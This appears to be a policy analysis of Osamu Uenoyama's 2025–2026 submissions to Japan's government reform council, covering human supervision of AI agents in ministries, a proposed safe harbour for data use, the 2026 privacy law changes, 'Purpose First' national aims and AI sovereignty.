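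The protection this gives depends on what the human does. Boston Consulting Group slides from August 2026 distinguish agents that only help with a limited task, agents that wait for a person's approval, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that act without explicit supervision. A ministry that cut its approval layers while also switching from agents that wait for approval to agents that a person watches would remove two safeguards at once. It would be safer to make one change and look at the errors before deciding on the other.

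### The study group on civil servants

The consultancy prepared those slides for a government study group on civil servants in the age of AI, which first met on 17 August 2026. The group has six members, including its chair, Osamu Umezaki of Hosei University, and its founding document does not list Uenoyama as one. Hisashi Matsumoto, who had chaired the council meetings where Uenoyama spoke, opened that meeting as minister for the civil service. But a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had called for such research in June, and no published document credits Uenoyama with the idea.

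The agenda nevertheless includes many of the same issues. In a briefing paper, the Cabinet Secretariat asks whether multi-stage decisions still make sense once ministries use AI, and how to stop officials losing skills by relying on it. It also points out that junior officials may get fewer chances to try things for themselves or watch their superiors make judgements. Staff of the Cabinet's personnel bureau are testing AI on their own administrative work.

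At the first meeting, participants agreed with Uenoyama on several points, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary, which does not name the speakers. One said that speeding up individual tasks raises productivity only so far, and that faster decisions require flatter organisations. Another thought that bottom-up reform does not produce results and commitment from the top matters most. This second view is a problem for any plan that relies on quick improvements, and for the hope behind Gennai that officials will reform their own work by writing skills. Participants also wanted government to be able to check an agent's decisions afterwards and to discuss failures openly.

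They differed on training. One suggested that people may need somewhere to practise the work AI has taken over, because future officials will never have done it and will lack the tacit knowledge for harder cases. Another thought officials would become capable in other ways, such as by spending more time outside the office seeing how policies work. The group planned five meetings and aims to report around January 2027.

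## Data rules, national purpose and AI sovereignty, December 2025 to December 2026

Uenoyama's December 2025 paper for the Reform Council ends with two pages on data, which he left out of his spoken remarks. In them, he complains that research and development effectively stops in both government and business whenever a dataset might contain even a little personal information, so many potentially useful AI projects never get past planning.

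### Why lawyers say no

He attributes this to the pressure organisations put on their legal and compliance departments, especially in Japan, to eliminate risk. The departments can't guarantee that for any project that uses real data, so he argues that their most rational choice is to do nothing.

Suppose a project would save a company ¥50 million but has a 1% chance of causing a leak that would cost ¥500 million. The expected loss is ¥5 million, so the company should go ahead. But the legal department would get much of the blame for a leak and no credit for the saving. If it has been told to accept no risk, it will refuse even a 0.01% chance of a leak, and better-informed lawyers would do the same because the fault is in the instructions.

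Uenoyama does not say how many projects end this way, and other members of the council gave different reasons why data goes unused. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's December minutes, Toshiaki Higashihara of Hitachi said companies keep data to themselves because they see it as a competitive asset. Joji Shishido, the law professor, said public bodies willing to share data often lack the staff to do it. Legal reassurance would not help much with either problem.

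### A safe harbour for data

Uenoyama's remedy is for someone outside the organisation to give it permission to proceed within certain limits. He wants guidelines that set the rules in advance, and a third party to check plans and give advice. He also wants something like a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from blame or penalty if they keep to stated conditions, with a review afterwards. The government would state which uses of personal information it permits and which it excludes, so that everyone knew what was allowed, rather than give every company free access to all of it.

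In a hypothetical example of our own, a city wants to use AI to predict which water pipes will burst, based on ten years of notes from phone calls about leaks. Most notes give only a place and a date, but some also include the caller's name or mention that she was on dialysis and needed her water back quickly. The city's lawyer cannot rule out personal information in any given note, so the project stops.

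Under Uenoyama's remedy, a guideline would already permit the use of such notes for maintenance once software had removed names and health details. It would exclude other uses, such as predicting which households might fall behind on their bills. A third party would read a sample of the cleaned notes and report what the software had missed. If a missed name was found later, reviewers would look into it, but staff would be protected from penalties only if they had followed the conditions, including the check.

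This protects the staff, but a resident whose illness became public would be harmed even if everybody had followed the guideline. Uenoyama does not say who would compensate her, or what would stop the third party from becoming as cautious as the lawyers. If it is blamed for every leak and gets no credit for useful projects, it will refuse too, and the city will have waited longer for the same answer. PKSHA also has an interest in easier rules, since it improves its products with data from its customers' conversations.

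Two other members focused more on how organisations look after data. In December, Shishido asked the government to do more work on rules for public bodies that handle personal data or use AI. In April 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, he said sound data governance, both within organisations and between those that share data, was central to the government's new bills. Tsugumasa Muraoka, the governor of Yamaguchi, warned at the same meeting that wider use of data could infringe people's rights. He asked for transparency and for careful design that took many possible uses into account. Their concerns are compatible with a safe harbour, but they affect the hardest part of creating one, which is setting its conditions.

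### The data and privacy laws of 2026

The government was already planning legislation on data use and privacy. Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital reform, presented the plans at the December meeting before Uenoyama spoke. Prime Minister Takaichi closed the meeting by ordering a legal framework for checking that data use is appropriate and a revision of the privacy law. The paper therefore probably did not prompt either order. Uenoyama did not mention the bills in his remarks in April, when they were before parliament.

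The Cabinet approved both bills on 7 April 2026 and parliament passed them on 10 July. The first amends the law on digital administration to create a certification scheme for projects that use data held by national bodies to make life more convenient for the public. These projects can also use private data. A certified company can ask national bodies for the data it needs. Before certifying a project, the government consults the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, on whether the plan is lawful. Cabinet Secretariat slides from July 2026 give the purpose as removing legal worries, which is very close to Uenoyama's argument.

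One example in the Cabinet Secretariat's April slides is AI that spots dangerous behaviour on building sites by combining site camera footage with accident data from national bodies. The footage may show identifiable workers, so a cautious legal department might well refuse such a project today.

The second law revises the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Companies will no longer need consent to pass personal data to others, or to collect sensitive information that is already public, if the data is used only to produce statistics. The government counts some AI development as producing statistics, presumably because a model, like an average, draws on many people's data without singling anyone out. That is often true, but models sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

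According to the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, this exception was the main dispute in parliament because it covers sensitive data such as medical histories, even with names and addresses attached. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the bill passed with votes from the ruling coalition as well as the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai. Each house also passed a supplementary resolution of 14 points. 三宅法律事務所's *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (2026) treats the resolutions as strong guidance for the detailed rules to come.

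The law also adds protections. A parent or other legal representative must be involved for children under 16. Companies must publicly disclose certain facts about how they handle facial-recognition data. The regulator can fine an offender the amount it gained from a serious violation. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the act also covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan while selling them goods or services.

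| Uenoyama's request | What the government's summary of the two bills contains |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in advance | Guidelines for certified projects, and privacy rules with worked examples |
| A third-party check | The privacy regulator's advice before certification |
| A safe harbour with later review | No general protection from penalties; new fines for serious violations |
| A line between permitted and excluded uses | No consent needed for statistics and some AI development; tighter rules on children's and facial data |

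The laws cover much of his list but omit the safe harbour. Certification will give a company good evidence that it acted in good faith, but no guarantee that it won't be punished. The scheme is also narrower than his proposal because it starts from data that national bodies hold, so a city that wanted to use only its own notes about leaks would probably fall outside it. The exception for statistics may help such projects, depending on the detailed rules.

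Nobody will be able to tell for some time whether lawyers have become bolder. The government published both laws on 17 July 2026. The certification scheme must start within 18 months of that date, and most of the privacy changes must take effect within two years. Some penalty provisions start earlier, on 17 January 2027, according to 渡邉 (2026), in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*. Companies will therefore face some of the new penalties before most of the new permissions take effect.

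### Purpose First

Uenoyama's third paper, for the meeting of 7 July 2026, is about the aims of national AI policy. Uenoyama argues that digital technology, DX and AI are all means, and that a country can keep them as means only if it first decides what it wants to achieve. He calls this principle Purpose First and considers it one of the most important principles for AI. He wanted Japan to begin by defining its national purpose, and drew four possible purposes from what he sees in industry:

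1. Raise productivity and overcome the shortage of workers through automation.
2. Make industry more competitive by combining AI with Japan's strengths in medicine, manufacturing and mobility, including robotics.
3. Improve people's lives and well-being through personalised education and medicine, and public services that reach people without an application. He thinks AI can increase the connections between people and support a society that includes those who are different.
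4. Strengthen science and the capacity of the state, including disaster response, national security and evidence-based policymaking.

He puts purpose first because he expects that AI will soon be more than a technology and will come to mirror the culture, values and national character a country wants to protect. He therefore thinks Japan should say in its own words what kind of AI society it wants, rather than superficially copy foreign successes.

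The four purposes are hard to disagree with, which limits their use. If AI saves nurses an hour a day, a hospital can employ fewer of them, which serves the first purpose, or let them spend the hour with patients, which serves the third. Uenoyama does not rank the purposes or say who should choose between them. The principle is more useful as a test of how government measures success. A ministry that measures how many officials use AI, rather than how long families wait for a benefit, has made AI the goal.

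The name also seems to conflict with the "AI First" operations at Level 4 of his five-level scale of reform. He does not define that term, but in business it usually means designing a process on the assumption that AI will do the work unless there is a reason to use a person. The two are compatible if the purpose is chosen first. A welfare office that wants to pay benefits quickly can set that goal, then design an AI First process to meet it. If it wants lonely pensioners to have company, the goal may rule out an AI First process. Uenoyama does not explain how the two fit together, and an official who had read only the December paper could easily start from the technology rather than the purpose.

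The meeting came at a poor time to influence the government's main AI plan. Three days later, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi announced that the government had settled the draft of its second AI Basic Plan. She also promised to work faster on a concrete picture of a society that runs on trustworthy AI, so the question of purpose remained at least partly open.

### What AI sovereignty means

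Uenoyama ended the July paper by asking the government's planned new council to say what AI sovereignty means for Japan, and did not define the term himself.

The ruling party had already offered a definition of AI sovereignty. The Japanese original of its white paper, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May, seven weeks before his paper. In the English edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a party subcommittee rejects both complete self-sufficiency and full dependence. It wants Japan to build its own capability where that is essential, work with friendly countries elsewhere, and be able to replace one supplier with another. It calls this "open, networked AI sovereignty" and regards domestic production as a means to it.

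The subcommittee wants Japan to secure its autonomy in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, while leaving private users free to choose the world's best technology. It also wants Japan to become an indispensable supplier by building on strengths such as chip-making equipment.

This is more usable than Uenoyama's question, but it doesn't define how much dependence is too much. One possible test is how long a ministry would need to replace a foreign model if the company withdrew it. Gennai, the government's AI service for its staff, offers several models to avoid depending on one. The July slides list five Japanese models for trial use, from NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks.

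The white paper also has an idea close to Uenoyama's mirror. The subcommittee is concerned about who decides what an AI system maximises and which values it prioritises, and wants people to be able to compare models on this and choose between them. Officials could test this by putting the same questions about, say, the care of elderly parents to a Japanese and an American model and seeing whether the answers reflect different values. A model built in Japan would not necessarily do better, since it may have been trained on much of the same text.

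Uenoyama's view of AI sovereignty has to be inferred from other statements. In 2024 he warned about foreign control of the services through which citizens encounter AI, and in 2026 he argued for craftsmanship over scale. These statements suggest that he would worry less about whether Japan owns a giant model than about who builds the services that run on such models. PKSHA builds these services itself, mostly with other companies' models. Its costs could rise if sovereignty were defined to require Japanese models, but it would benefit from a definition centred on applications.

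### A new council without Uenoyama

Uenoyama is not a member of the council that he hoped would answer these questions. Takaichi announced on 29 June 2026 that the Reform Council would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On 7 July Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the government wanted one body to handle both digital reform and the regulatory changes that AI requires. The Cabinet set up the new council on 20 October and abolished the old one, so Uenoyama lost his seat. The Digital Agency now provides the secretariat.

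日本時事新聞 lists the ten expert members. Four were on the old council: Shishido, Muraoka, the economist Makiko Nakamuro and Takahiro Sato, the mayor of Yamagata. Yutaka Matsuo, Uenoyama's former supervisor and PKSHA's technical adviser, is among the six newcomers. The other newcomers are two law and policy academics and executives from Sony's computer science laboratory, IBM Japan and the robot maker Yaskawa Electric. Higashihara and the lawyer Takane Hori also lost their seats.

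The government's reason for dropping Uenoyama is unclear. It may have wanted only one person with ties to PKSHA, or more lawyers for a council that will rewrite regulations. The new council takes over the old one's unfinished work, so it can still take up his proposals. His November author profile at Toyo Keizai Online still listed the abolished council, along with his post as an adviser to the Digital Agency.

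The new council first met on 22 October, for 30 minutes. Kihara, who co-chairs it with digital minister Toshiharu Furukawa, asked for an interim summary by the end of the year. The summary is to cover what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030, principles for reform, and a plan to speed up the use of AI. The first item is close to what Uenoyama wanted. According to 日本時事新聞, the government's discussion paper also proposes measuring results, such as hours saved, as well as how many organisations have adopted AI.

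The discussion paper comes closer to a safe harbour than the summer's laws do. It proposes that the government should in principle fully allow safe trials that gather data for AI development, and should update rules as it learns about the risks. These are still proposals, and none would protect a company's lawyers from blame.

Several members took up Uenoyama's themes, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026). Matsuo presented eleven aims for 2030, including higher productivity with fewer workers, personalised public services and the export of craft skills built into AI and robots. These overlap heavily with Uenoyama's four purposes, but Matsuo also wanted Japan to keep the ability to develop AI at home. Akio Yamaguchi of IBM Japan divided AI into applications, models, data, computing power, and data centres with their electricity. He wanted Japan to secure autonomy in each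 through domestic development, a wider choice of suppliers and cooperation with partner countries. Uenoyama's five fingers of 2024 were a similar division, but they included citizens and did not list data separately.

Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's laboratory challenged the premise, shared by Uenoyama and the government, that Japan will lack workers. Kitano expects AI to become better than 95% of people at 95% of their tasks before long, and said that Japan should prepare for a surplus of people as well as a shortage. If Kitano is right, automation will resolve the labour shortage, the first of Uenoyama's four purposes, and Japan will need to decide how people without jobs should live. A statement of national purpose would then matter even more, but it would be wrong to start it with labour shortage.

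### Regulation and advanced AI

The new council has also taken up risks that Uenoyama's papers do not discuss. Its discussion paper raises the possibility of rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, and the question of whether the government should continually evaluate advanced AI. It also proposes a review of the 2025 AI law. For AI agents, it proposes safeguards around the whole system, including proof of identity, limits on what an agent may do and logs of its actions. Shishido wants the government to gather information from AI developers, partly through legally required reports, and to warn the public quickly. Kihara has left the detailed work on AI governance until after the new year.

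In his three submissions, Uenoyama does not propose safety tests or licences for advanced models. This does not show that he opposes either, since he was writing for a council on administrative reform, about officials' work, data and national aims. His column of 9 November 2026 was again about AI and jobs.

His view also cannot be inferred from the safe harbour, which he proposed for data. Letting people proceed and reviewing the results later makes sense when a mistake exposes some names in a city's telephone notes, because the city can correct it and improve the guideline. A model that could help someone attack a power grid has to be checked before release, so the approach makes much less sense there. Nothing in the three papers suggests that Uenoyama would extend it to such models.
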